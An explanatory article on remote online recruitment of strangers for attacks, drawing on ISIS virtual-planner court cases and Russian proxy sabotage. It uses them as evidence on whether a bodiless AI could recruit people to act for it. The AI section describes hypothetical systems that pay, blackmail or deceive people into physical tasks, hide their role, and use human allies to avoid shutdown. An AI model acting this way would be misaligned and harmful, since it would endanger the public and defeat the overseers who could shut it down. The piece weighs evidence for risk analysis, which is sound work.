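# Remote online recruitment of strangers for physical attacks and sabotage

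## What remote recruitment is, and why it is raised in debates about AI

Remote recruitment is the use of online messages to get a stranger, usually in another country, to carry out a physical attack or an act of sabotage. The jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS) used it from about 2014 to guide supporters in Europe, Asia and Australia. Western officials say Russia's intelligence services have used it since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to arrange arson and vandalism across Europe. The two campaigns had very different causes but worked in much the same way. Someone abroad gets in touch with a person through a messaging app, and the two agree on a task. The recruit carries it out, or tries to, and then sends back proof, usually pictures or video.

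Writers on AI risk have described a similar arrangement since at least 2008, in which a computer program replaces the person abroad. They want to know whether an AI system without a body could get people to do physical work for it. The human campaigns are the closest thing to real-world evidence on this question, because their planners and handlers also had to work largely online.

### Who does what, and who knows what

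The sponsor is the state service, armed group or other actor whose purposes the act serves. The recruit is the person who carries it out, whatever their motive. A handler gives the recruit tasks and receives proof that they were done. An intermediary, or cut-out, may stand between sponsor and recruit so that neither can identify the other.

A virtual planner, sometimes called a virtual entrepreneur, virtual plotter or cybercoach, is a handler who belongs to a terrorist group and guides an attacker in another country through online messages. A disposable agent is an untrained recruit, usually paid, whose arrest does the sponsor little harm. Researchers who find that sponsors reuse many of these recruits prefer the term "low-level agent". An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

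Attacks differ in how much the sponsor puts into them, and Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, give cases across the whole range:

- In an inspired attack the group supplies only the idea. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing is an example, influenced at least in part by an al-Qaeda preacher's online sermons.
- In a coached attack the group advises from afar. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined ISIS, went over the logistics of several possible plots with Junead Khan, a delivery driver in Britain, whom police arrested before he could strike.
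- In a directed attack the group sets the plan. Rachid Kassim, ISIS's planner for Europe, assigned a 23-year-old Frenchwoman an attack in which the police were to kill her, and when she lost her appetite for it he put her in touch with two women preparing a different one.

The boundaries are soft. Hussain also told Khan what to do when police reached the scene, which is closer to direction than to advice.

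Kassim's recruit was witting, and she recorded a video declaring her allegiance to ISIS. An unwitting recruit does not know who the sponsor is or what the task is for. Someone who photographs a rail depot believing the pictures are for a surveying firm would be unwitting, and so would someone who knows he is committing arson but thinks a local gang ordered it. The arsonist could still go to prison, but his ignorance of who ordered the attack can protect the sponsor.

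Remote recruitment can also make attribution harder. Attribution is a finding by a court, government or researcher that a particular sponsor was responsible for an act. These findings vary widely in strength. A verdict after a contested trial is stronger evidence than an unnamed official's remark to a newspaper.

All sponsors who work this way face what economists call the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act as you wish when you cannot fully observe or control them. In one example from the Moscow Times article *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*, Dylan Earl, a petty criminal who recruited four other men for an arson at a London warehouse, reportedly had his £9,000 fee cut because he did not wait for his handlers' final confirmation.

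### From sermons to paid strangers

Before ISIS, the best-known figure in online incitement was Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher and official of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen who died in a US airstrike in 2011. By one count that Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman cite, his videos and writings influenced around 90 known extremists in Europe and the United States. They describe his method as putting out a call and hoping someone would answer. This slightly overstates the contrast with what came later, because Awlaki also helped plan the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and exchanged emails with Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, that same year. Still, his sermons were one-way communication, and a few emails did not amount to a system for managing attackers.

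Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman give two reasons why al-Qaeda failed when it tried to build such a system. It preferred complicated attacks, which are easier to bungle and disrupt. It also lacked the technology. Social media had not yet spread everywhere, and neither had end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and receiver can read them. Without encryption, they argue, the authorities would have broken up essentially every plot of this kind.

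ISIS had both, and organised around them. Its external operations division gave each virtual planner a region that matched his nationality and languages. The planners stayed in constant two-way contact with recruits, so they could answer doubts one by one and exert some of the social pressure of an in-person cell. Indian intelligence officials believed the planner for South Asia was in touch with more than 800 Indians through Facebook and WhatsApp.

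Some of these contacts were not complete strangers. Most supporters had never met the operatives they were plotting with, but planners could draw on people they knew, even slightly, from home. Australian police said that the ISIS planner Neil Prakash and a cell plotting an attack in 2015 both had links to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne. Such ties make it harder to generalise from these cases to a sponsor with no past or home town.

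Remote planning was also something of a fallback for ISIS. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that the group relied on it after military pressure, police work and tighter Turkish border security had made it harder to send trained fighters home. The article judges that remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by returning fighters. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman rate the approach more highly, calling it "low-cost, high-reward", but acknowledge that untrained recruits often cannot carry out a handler's instructions well and that online direction exposes a cell to electronic surveillance.

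Russia seems to have turned to remote recruitment in a similar way, after losing more capable people. In November 2022 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, said that European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies (MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, 2022). He called this the most significant strategic blow against the Russian intelligence services in recent European history. Britain had already removed 23 Russian spies posing as diplomats, and had since refused over 100 diplomatic visa applications to stop Russia from replacing them. By October 2024 expulsions since the invasion of Ukraine had passed 750, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. McCallum said then that Russian state actors had turned to proxies, which had made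 their operations less professional and easier to disrupt. The proxies included criminals and private intelligence operatives, and he described Iran as doing much the same, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Russian spies plotting to cause mayhem on streets of UK and Europe*.

Intelligence officials told the Financial Times, in an investigation reported by The Moscow Times, that after the expulsions Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU) and its security service (the FSB) looked to criminals, migrants and the unemployed, who would carry out surveillance, arson, assault or vandalism for small sums. Former members of the Wagner mercenary group did some of the recruiting. They had previously signed up fighters in poor Russian regions and knew how to talk to such an audience. The newspaper wrote that the change may have increased capacity and lowered costs while reducing competence and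 secrecy, and that the authorities had thwarted more plots than the recruits had completed.

I would put only moderate weight on the expulsions as the explanation.

The officials who offer it work for the governments that ordered them, and the invasion itself gave Moscow new reasons for sabotage around the same time.

ISIS wanted publicity for its attacks, whereas an intelligence service hiring an arsonist generally wants to hide its role. The day after Anis Amri drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, ISIS's news agency claimed the attack, and four days later the group released a video of him pledging loyalty to its leader. ISIS's record therefore helps show whether strangers will act and how well they do it, but is much less useful for judging whether a sponsor can stay hidden.

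### The argument about AI

A common objection to scenarios in which AI systems overpower humanity is that software cannot touch anything. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an online essay on AI risk, summarizes the objection as the idea that computers cannot hurt us because they have no arms and legs. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider threats, states more carefully that AI systems have limited ability to act directly on physical objects, and so less scope than people to commit murder or sabotage infrastructure, although robots and drones are narrowing the gap.

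Experts disagree about how fast robots are closing the gap with human dexterity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well, however much investors spend on training them. If he is right, people remain the obvious substitute for robots in physical tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to interact with the physical world.

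Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the best-known version of the reply in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an online appeal on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the scenario. In it, an AI system works out how to design proteins for specific functions and has commercial laboratories make the ingredients. It then finds at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into mixing them. The mixture becomes a primitive molecular machine, which the system uses to build better ones.

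Almost all the difficulty in this story is technical, because the person runs only one errand and need not understand it. In other versions, people do much more. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, AI systems recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and the allies rent servers and buy property where the systems can operate safe from shutdown. The systems would have to maintain lasting relationships with many people, much as an organisation does.

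*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also compares AIs to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a jailed boss already has an organisation, a reputation and people outside who fear him, whereas a handler who approaches a stranger on Telegram may have none of these. Remote recruitment is harder, so it is a more informative comparison.

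Written out as premises, the reply runs like this:

1. An AI system pursuing a harmful goal would need some physical acts that it could not perform through machines.
2. It could contact people online and offer them money, arguments, threats or lies.
3. Some of those people would do as it asked.
4. They would do it competently enough for the acts to succeed.
5. The system's role would stay hidden long enough for the plan to go through.
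6. The results, singly or together, would be large enough to matter.

If all six premises hold, the lack of a body would not make such a system safe. Premise 1 supposes a system with a harmful goal, and arson cases cannot show whether such a system will exist. Premise 2 concerns what AI systems can do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform could both persuade people and pay for their services. The other four premises are about people, so the record of human handlers is evidence about them.

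In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that a system without a robotic body can have influence through organisations and human operators, but they insist that evidence for one step in a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. This is a reason to assess the premises separately. A sceptical commenter on the MIRI appeal made a similar complaint, comparing takeover stories that leave their assumptions unstated to a business plan with the middle step missing.

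### What the precedents would have to show

Of the four, compliance is the easiest to illustrate but one of the hardest to measure. A handful of convictions proves that some strangers agree, but the argument depends on how often they do. Measuring that rate requires knowing how many people a handler approached as well as how many acted. The figure of 800 Indians in touch with one ISIS planner is a count of contacts, not attackers. The argument could still hold at a low rate, because software can send many messages with little effort. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that a failed attempt may leak part of the plan.

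How much skill a recruit needs depends on the task. Driving a vehicle into a crowd takes no training, but laboratory work of the kind Yudkowsky imagined does, even if the person following the instructions doesn't know what they are for. Precedents for that scenario would therefore have to involve recruits doing skilled work, or handlers dividing a difficult plan into tasks that unskilled people can manage.

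A sponsor who stays hidden from the recruit may still be identified by the police, which matters more. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation doubts that AI could easily cause extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that, to cause it, an AI system would have to hide its actions for long enough to succeed and persuade humans to help. Exposure may also do more harm to an AI system than to a government. Russia lost several hundred intelligence officers in Europe and found other people to use. An AI system's operators may shut it down if they discover what it is doing, although Cold Takes supposes that human allies could help it avoid that.

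How large an attack must be to matter in this debate depends on the concern. MIRI asked for ways to get from an internet-connected computer to control over substantial physical resources, and burning down a warehouse does not give anyone that control. One commenter made the same point about Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, arguing that wrecking equipment is far from taking useful command of it. If the concern is that an AI system could arrange individual attacks, much smaller incidents are relevant. Amri killed 12 people in Berlin with a hijacked truck after at least one exchange with ISIS operatives over Telegram, though Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman could not yet tell how much those operatives had contributed.

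## Court records of the ISIS virtual planners

American prosecutions provide the fullest public account of what ISIS's virtual planners contributed to attacks. When the FBI searched a suspect's phone or put an informant in contact with him, it often obtained the planner's messages, which prosecutors later quoted in court. By March 2017, public records linked ISIS planners to 14 American cases involving 19 people. At least eight of these cases involved plots or attacks inside the United States, out of a total of 38 ISIS-inspired plots and attacks there over three years. The other cases included attempts to travel to Syria.

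Court files are good evidence of who wrote what, in what order, and who did which job, but poor evidence of how often the method worked. The authorities open a file only on people they have noticed, so the files omit recruits who escaped attention and nearly everyone who ignored a planner's message. Prosecutors also choose what to quote, often in documents that argue for a long sentence. Most of the defendants discussed below pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the prosecution's version of events in their cases.

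### The planners

The most sustained attempts to arrange attacks in the United States came from about a dozen English-speaking ISIS members in Raqqa, Syria, most of them Westerners. The FBI nicknamed them the Legion. The best known was Junaid Hussain, the British hacker who coached Junead Khan and had left for Syria in 2013 while on bail. Reyaad Khan and Raphael Hostey, also from Britain, worked alongside him. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who called himself Abu Issa al-Amriki online, coordinated closely with the Legion but was not a member of it. Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, a Somali-American who used the alias Miski, wrote from Somalia, where he had gone to join the militia al-Shabaab.

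It remains unclear whether ISIS's leaders gave these men orders or left them to improvise. Few of them stayed active for long. Airstrikes killed Hussain in August 2015 and al-Sudani in April 2016, and Miski turned himself in to Somali authorities in late 2015.

### Four American cases

Munir Abdulkader, a former chemistry student in Ohio, began praising ISIS on Twitter in the summer of 2014. Two of his cousins had died fighting in Syria, and he wrote that he wanted to be a martyr too, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of United States* (2016). He carried on after FBI agents questioned his older brother and after reporters spoke to his mother. By early 2015 he had applied for a passport and was saving money to join ISIS in Syria.

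In late April Abdulkader postponed the trip because the authorities were arresting other Americans who tried to make it. Hussain told him that travel was too risky and that he should attack at home. Prosecutors described this as an instruction, but Abdulkader already had doubts about travelling, so he needed little persuading.

They worked out the plot together in May. Hussain had suggested military bases, but Abdulkader kept returning to a police station, where he expected less security, and asked whether such an attack was religiously permissible. Hussain then laid out a plan to murder a soldier at the soldier's home, film the killing, and afterward attack the police station. Abdulkader wanted a soldier who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Hussain sent him one man's personal details and pictures the same day, and the man's home address three days later.

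The soldier's details may have been the most useful thing Hussain supplied, since a student in Ohio might have struggled to find them. ISIS had other sources of such data. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Position of the United States* says that a defendant put about 1,300 military members and government employees at risk by giving the group private information.

Hussain designed the attack for two people, and the second was an FBI source who had known Abdulkader since January. The source sat with Abdulkader while he exchanged messages with Hussain, went with him to look at the police station and to practise at a shooting range, and arranged the purchase of a rifle. Agents arrested Abdulkader on 21 May, moments after he put the rifle in the car.

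It is hard to say how far Abdulkader would have got with Hussain alone. His lawyer told the judge that he had "Hussain in one ear" and the informant in the other, according to AP's *Ex-chemistry student gets 20 years in plot to behead US vet*. Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who wrote a report for the defence, argued that the informant had given Abdulkader means he would not otherwise have had. The prosecutor answered that Abdulkader had endorsed beheadings months before the informant became involved, and that he "was the one who reached out" to ISIS, as quoted in the Springfield News-Sun's *Decades in prison for West Chester man in Ohio terror plot*.

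The evidence that Abdulkader supported ISIS is strong, but the FBI provided both his partner and his gun. The case therefore shows that Hussain could direct a willing man towards a target, but not whether Hussain could have got him to carry out the attack. The judge sentenced Abdulkader to 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Man Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Plot to Attack*. Prosecutors had asked for 25 and the defence for five.

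Emanuel Lutchman, an ISIS supporter in New York state, found al-Sudani's contact details in an ISIS document and wrote to him in December 2015. He wanted to join the group in Libya. Al-Sudani told him to prove himself first with an attack in the United States, and promised to vouch for him once he reached Libya. Al-Sudani also chose the date, New Year's Eve, when there would be crowds, and asked for a video of Lutchman declaring allegiance to ISIS.

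Lutchman gathered three accomplices, all of whom were working for the FBI. On 28 December he chose a restaurant in Rochester as the target. Two days later he recorded the video, and agents arrested him immediately afterwards. Al-Sudani had given advice and moral support throughout, without realising that Lutchman was the only real member of the cell he was running.

Al-Sudani then made a similar mistake himself. Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former member of the Virginia Army National Guard, had met an ISIS facilitator in person in Nigeria in 2015 and thought about joining the group in Libya. He made contact with al-Sudani online while in Sierra Leone on his way home. According to court filings described in *Shining Light on the "Going Dark" Phenomenon* (Pereira, 2021), Jalloh wanted to carry out an attack but was unsure he could go through with it. Al-Sudani put him in touch with a man in the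 United States who he thought could help, but the man was an FBI source.

Jalloh met the source in April 2016 and talked about an attack like Nidal Hasan's at Fort Hood. Al-Sudani died in an airstrike the same month. In July the FBI arrested Jalloh after he tried to buy a weapon, and he later received an 11-year sentence.

Al-Sudani also arranged two money transfers, totaling $700, through a relative of Jalloh's in Sierra Leone. The relative reportedly handed the money to a contact of al-Sudani's, which looks more like a payment to ISIS than ISIS funding for Jalloh. The extremism researcher Seamus Hughes, whose work Pereira cites, has called a different case, that of Mohamed Elshinawy, the only ISIS-funded plot in the United States. The transfers are therefore weak evidence that planners paid their recruits.

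Jalloh left prison in December 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Old Dominion shooting suspect previously convicted for ISIS support* (2026). On 12 March 2026 he walked into a classroom at Old Dominion University in Virginia, asked whether it was a class for trainee army officers, and opened fire. He killed the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Shah, and wounded two students before cadets overpowered and killed him. Someone had sold him the gun illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Smithfield man pleads guilty to illegally selling the firearm*.

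By then al-Sudani had been dead for almost ten years. Jalloh attacked the kind of target he had talked about in 2016, which suggests that the intention was his own and that al-Sudani had mainly offered company and reassurance. It is harder to tell whether anyone else was guiding him in 2026. According to Old Dominion University's *Post-Action Review* (2026), the FBI and the federal probation office declined to meet the lawyers who carried out the review.

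Abdulkader, Lutchman and Jalloh each had an informant close to him, so investigators could follow much of what happened. The crucial messages are missing for the attack in Garland, Texas. On 3 May 2015 Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi opened fire outside a contest for cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. They wounded a guard, and police shot both men dead.

Simpson had tried to join al-Shabaab in 2009, before ISIS existed. From December 2014 he exchanged private messages with Miski, who passed on a preacher's interpretation of one of Simpson's dreams. The preacher promised Simpson a reward that jihadist preachers associate with suicide attacks. A week before the contest Simpson complained about it on Twitter, and Miski publicly urged Americans to attack it. Simpson was also in touch with Hussain, who posted messages hinting at the shooting an hour before it began.

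James Comey, then director of the FBI, later disclosed that one of the gunmen had exchanged 109 encrypted messages that day with a terrorist overseas, reportedly Hussain. The FBI could not read the messages, which may have contained detailed instructions or only encouragement. Hussain told Abdulkader that he had directed the attack, but he had good reason to exaggerate, because ISIS wanted the credit and claimed the shooting two days later. The public record shows when Simpson was in contact with planners, but not that any of them planned the attack.

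### What the planners added

The American files contain little sign of skilled military planning. Much of the planners' role was giving permission. Munther Omar Saleh, a college student in New York, asked Hussain whether his friend Fareed Mumuni could attack the police and deliberately die doing so. Hussain said yes and asked for a video. Saleh accepted this answer from a former hacker, although extremists had once taken such questions to clerics.

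Planners could also persuade a wavering recruit to go ahead at the last moment. In July 2016, a Syrian refugee who meant to bomb a concert in Ansbach, Germany, lost confidence when he saw the heavy security. His planner told him by chat to forget the festival and walk into a restaurant, according to The Irish Times' *Islamic State adds a layer of sophistication in Europe*. The surviving messages show that the planner persuaded him to attack the new target within one conversation. The bomber killed only himself but wounded 15 people, four of them seriously.

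The planners also supplied contacts. Hussain gave Jalil Aziz, a supporter in Pennsylvania who ran dozens of pro-ISIS accounts, a Turkish phone number for use by someone who hoped to reach Syria. If that failed, the traveller was to write to Hostey. Recruits sometimes acted as go-betweens. Usaamah Rahim, in Massachusetts, talked with Hussain about murdering the woman who had organised the Garland contest and passed the instructions on to David Daoud Wright. Pereira found no evidence that Wright or the third member of the group, Nicholas Rovinski, dealt with Hussain directly.

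Hussain and al-Sudani both prepared recruits for arrest by telling them to keep a weapon at hand and fight. When officers approached Rahim in June 2015, he came at them with a knife, and they shot him dead. Mumuni stabbed an FBI agent who had come to search his home, but the blade did not get through the agent's body armour. The advice was so similar from case to case that the planners may have shared a script. The advice also helped ISIS benefit from plots the police had already discovered. After Rahim's death, Hussain announced online that he had encouraged Rahim to carry a knife.

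Publicity also explains why the planners asked for videos. Pereira notes that ISIS never released an allegiance video from an attacker in the United States, though it did after several attacks in Europe. A recruit's recording required no resources from the planner and let ISIS claim an attack it might have known little about.

### Help on the ground in France and India

Rachid Kassim, a French planner, had more success in bringing recruits together. Al-Sudani had tried to do the same with Jalloh, but Kassim introduced his recruits to real accomplices. According to The Irish Times, Kassim guided two young Frenchmen who cut a priest's throat in Normandy in July 2016. In September he brought together three women for a car bombing outside Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, but the attack failed. Investigators at first thought two of the plots he was involved in were the work of people acting alone.

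Plotters who wanted guns and explosives needed more help than messages could provide, at least in a country with strict gun laws. In Hyderabad, India, ISIS planners spent 17 months guiding a young engineer, Mohammed Ibrahim Yazdani, and the helpers he recruited. A New York Times account carried by Asharq Al-Awsat draws on the interrogation records of three of the eight suspects. The planners vetted each new member, stayed in almost constant touch, and sent the men to hidden pickup points for weapons and for chemicals used in explosives. The pistols and ammunition were in a bag hanging from a tree.

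Investigators believe the planners organised these deliveries from Syria, but somebody in India still had to obtain the weapons and leave them for the recruits. Officials in the United States and Europe were trying at the time to identify the criminal networks that ISIS used as middlemen in such attacks, so the Hyderabad cell was probably not the only one with local suppliers. The recruits never met their handlers, but the plot relied on more than messages. ISIS already had money and criminal contacts, which a new sponsor working only online would first have to acquire.

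Even with this help, the cell never carried out an attack. Police arrested the men in June 2016, shortly after their last exchanges with the planners. The suspects could not describe the people who had been directing them or confirm their nationalities. This account rests on what suspects told interrogators, so its finer details may be unreliable.

### Willing recruits and one refusal

Yazdani, like Lutchman, made the first approach, seeking al-Sudani's advice on moving his family to Syria. Abdulkader and Jalloh had also wanted to join ISIS abroad before they plotted at home. In all these cases, the planners gave people who already wanted to serve ISIS a different way to do it, and did not have to persuade indifferent strangers to become violent on the group's behalf.

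However, members of the Legion also wrote to Americans systematically. Pereira describes a usual sequence in which someone declared support for ISIS on social media, and then either that person or a recruiter opened a private conversation. Planners could see from these public posts who might be receptive before spending any effort on recruitment, and the FBI could see this too.

Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota is the clearest example of someone who turned a planner down. In 2014 he was debating with ISIS members on social media when they referred him to Hussain and Reyaad Khan, who asked him to carry out an attack in the United States. He refused. This is publicly known largely because he was later convicted of lying about the contact. Anyone who refused and told the truth, or whom the FBI never questioned, would probably have left no case.

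Comparing the one refusal with the dozen or so people who went along therefore does not give a refusal rate. Comey said in 2015 that the FBI was investigating more than 900 suspected ISIS sympathisers across all fifty states. Of the 172 people whom prosecutors charged between 2015 and 2019, Pereira found evidence of direct contact with a planner for only 13. Neither figure is a count of the people the planners approached. The cases are also a weaker precedent for AI than they may seem, because nearly all the people who agreed already admired ISIS.

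### Informants on both sides of the screen

A planner in Raqqa could not see who was with his recruit. According to Pereira, the authorities used undercover sources against at least six of the 13 Americans in direct contact with planners, including Abdulkader, Lutchman, Jalloh and Simpson. Simpson's case shows that having a source in place did not guarantee that the FBI would stop an attack.

Justin Sullivan, in North Carolina, came to the FBI's attention after his father called 911 in April 2015 because Sullivan was destroying Buddha statues in the house. On the call, his father wondered whether ISIS was involved. About a month later, an undercover source began writing to Sullivan online. Sullivan asked the source to join a mass shooting he had been planning with Hussain and to make equipment for it. He eventually offered to pay the source to kill his parents, who had threatened to call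 the police. Agents arrested Sullivan in June and then recovered deleted messages to Hussain from his phone.

Sullivan had also murdered an elderly neighbour in December 2014. Pereira lists this killing among four attacks that planners directed, because he counts any direct contact between an attacker and a planner as direction. That overstates Hussain's role, because nobody has fully established why Sullivan killed the man, and contact with a planner is not enough to explain it.

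Some recruits tried to check who they were talking to. When an FBI source approached Saleh and offered the name of a known ISIS facilitator, Saleh replied that ISIS officials had ordered him not to speak to anyone until a person of authority vouched for them. The precaution defeated that approach, but agents kept Saleh under surveillance for several months, tracked his online searches and watched him shop. He and an accomplice were arrested after they eventually noticed a car trailing them and ran at it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Sentencing Memorandum*, prosecutors asked for 53 years for Saleh and 85 for Mumuni.

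Stricter screening would also have made recruiting harder. Joshua Geltzer, a former Obama administration official, told Pereira that ISIS had to let new people into its private chatrooms if it wanted to grow, and that every newcomer was a security risk. British agents posing as ISIS supporters reportedly sent Hussain a link that gave them access to his phone when he opened it. They could then see whom he was writing to in the West and where he was in Syria, where an American airstrike later killed him.

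## Plot counts and the dispute over whether remote direction worked

To judge how often remote direction worked, researchers usually start from two counts of plots, one for the United States and one for Europe. Each happens to include 38 plots.

### The American and European counts

The American count covers 38 plots from March 2014 to March 2017 and lists eight as involving planners. It draws on court filings and on interviews with law enforcement officials, lawyers and reporters. A plot counted as one of the eight if it involved digital contact with a planner, even if the planner did not direct it. Planners did not run all eight, which include Garland, where their role is unproven, and the case of Jalil Aziz, whose known dealings with Hussain concerned someone else's journey to Syria.

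Most of the eight plots date from 2015. The usual breakdown puts six in that year and one in 2016, although sorting them by the date of the charges puts seven in 2015. Cases take time to reach court, so the 2016 figure was still provisional in early 2017.

Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, examined 38 well-documented plots in Europe with some link to ISIS, both launched and foiled, from January 2014 through October 2016. Later writers disagree about how many involved online instruction from members of ISIS's networks. Some say 19, or half, while Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, says "at least 16", evidently citing the same study.

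The counts probably differ because their definitions differ. Three of the 19 plots involved people who had been foreign fighters, and excluding those plots leaves 16. Dass doesn't show this subtraction, but it would fit the way writers on terrorism commonly use the term "virtually planned". According to HSToday, such a plot involves sustained online guidance from ISIS operatives and no physical connection to the group, such as a perpetrator having trained or fought with it.

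Even the count of 16 may be too high. The appendix to *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* describes about 13 plots in terms such as "instructed online", and it qualifies some of these descriptions with "likely" or "possible". The study links 12 other plots, with high certainty, to ISIS's section for international operations and the network of Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the November 2015 attacks in Paris. Nearly all of these involved returning fighters.

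On these figures, planners were involved in a larger share of plots in Europe than in the United States, but the European set was limited to plots with some link to ISIS, while the American set also included plots based on inspiration alone. From their own count, Nesser and his co-authors found that more terrorists were receiving instructions online than before, but they thought it premature to speak of a new paradigm in recruitment.

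### Replacement for a network, or coaching for amateurs

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman made the boldest case for remote direction. They argued that online planners could provide the services that physical networks once did, and that this had helped turn the "bungling wannabes" of a decade earlier into more dangerous attackers. A planner could encourage a recruit, help choose a target, give technical advice and introduce accomplices without exposing the network's most valuable people to arrest. They accepted that social pressure is probably stronger in person. However, many potential attackers have no local cell to join, and anyone can join one online.

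Most of the plots they themselves cite failed, including Junead Khan's plot, Kassim's car bomb in Paris and the Australian plot linked to Neil Prakash. In September 2016 Indonesian police disrupted a cell on the island of Batam that was working with the ISIS planner Bahrun Naim on a rocket attack against Marina Bay in Singapore. The members had been measuring the distance to the target. Naim intended to send technicians later to make the explosives, so even he did not expect to direct that skilled work by message.

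Sceptics replied that planners had little or no control over the people they coached, who were often naive, indiscreet, incapable or mentally ill. A planner could not judge a recruit's abilities from a distance and did not know the local area. One planner wanted his recruit to drive into a crowd, but the man had no driving permit and used an axe instead. Another recruit accidentally shot himself in the leg. The pistols that ISIS arranged for the Hyderabad cell were rusty and the ammunition was unusable. The men also could not produce a working explosive from the video their handler sent. In New York, Lutchman relied on FBI sources for the $40 to buy his equipment.

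The sceptics also pointed out that a planner and a recruit with no prior connection generally have to find each other in the open, a weakness that better encryption does not fix. An undercover officer also has an advantage over a planner in Syria because he can meet the recruit in person.

A 2017 plot in Australia is a harder case for both sides. One of four Lebanese-Australian brothers, an ISIS commander in Syria, put the others in touch with a planner, and ISIS sent them instructions and bomb components from Turkey. Police concluded the brothers had assembled a fully functioning device, which is more than most coached recruits managed. On 15 July one brother went to the airport to fly to the Middle East, but the men abandoned their plan to put the bomb on his flight, possibly because the luggage was too heavy. Police built a replica and said airport security detected it every time.

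The planner's technical help was therefore real, but the plot also involved a parcel of parts and a family connection. Lebanese officials say they had been monitoring the brothers' phones since 2016 because of the commander, so the family connection that made the brothers trust ISIS also seems to have made them easier to find.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about competence overall, but they are less convincing when they treat the method as close to a joke. In their accounts, a bomber who kills only himself looks like a failure, but the one in Ansbach also wounded 15 people. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman were also making a claim about effort. A planner could accept many failures if each took him only some messages, and foiled plots still used up police time. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* describes ISIS's activity, together with the refugee situation, as exhausting the capacity of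 European security services.

### Completion rates and deaths

The best available completion rate comes from Dass, who analysed 57 plots that ISIS directed remotely between 2014 and 2020. He found that 89 percent failed, which leaves about six successes. Most of the successful attackers used simple means such as knives and vehicles. Dass suggests that plots failed because online messages were vulnerable to interception and because the plots lacked experienced people on the ground.

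There is no equally good figure for attacks that ISIS only inspired. The closest comparison is with "frustrated travellers", people who tried to reach Syria, could not, and turned to plotting at home. Between January 2014 and June 2019 they were behind 25 plots in Europe, and eight of these, about a third, resulted in attacks, against roughly a tenth in Dass's set. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since an attack can go ahead and still fail, and some frustrated travellers also had planners. But the comparison does not support the idea that coaching made an attacker more likely to succeed.

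Deaths are easier to count, although it is often unclear how much a planner contributed to them. These are the main fatal attacks in Europe up to 2017 for which someone has suggested a planner's involvement:

| Attack | Victims killed | Evidence of remote guidance | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amedy Coulibaly's attacks, Paris, January 2015 | 5 | Possible online instruction | He had belonged to a jihadist network dating back to 2003 |
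| Home of a policeman near Paris, 2016 | 2 | Suspected influence of a planner | Influence is not direction |
| Church in Normandy, July 2016 | 1 | Kassim guided both attackers | Few; sceptics accept this case |
| Christmas market, Berlin, December 2016 | 12 | Telegram contact with ISIS operatives | Amri also had jihadist mentors in Germany |
| Stockholm truck attack, April 2017 | 5 | Two ISIS planners guided the attacker through messaging apps, according to Dass | How much they contributed is unclear |

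In 2017, the sceptics firmly attributed only one death to remote coaching, that of the priest in Normandy. The Stockholm attack was probably remotely coached too, which would make their count too low. Even so, on the most generous assumption about planners' involvement, the four attacks from 2015 and 2016 account for only 20 deaths. Hegghammer (2016), in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, counts 273 people killed in jihadist attacks in Europe from 2014 to 2016.

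Most of those 273 people died in three attacks. ISIS had trained and dispatched the cells that struck Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016. The third was the July 2016 truck attack in Nice, which killed 86 people. By late 2017, no evidence had emerged that the driver had communicated with terrorists abroad. Trained cells were far more lethal than coached recruits, but the Nice driver, who had no known planner, also killed more people than any coached attacker in Europe. For the simplest attacks, a planner's practical advice seems to have added little.

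### What the counts leave out

None of these sets is a random sample. Police often learn about a planner from a phone they seize during an arrest, but an attacker who dies may leave nothing they can read. If some supposedly inspired attacks involved planners whose role went undetected, as Kassim's did at first, Dass's failure rate may be too high. Stings may also raise it, because an informant can take a plot further than the recruit would have got alone, and the arrest then counts as another failure.

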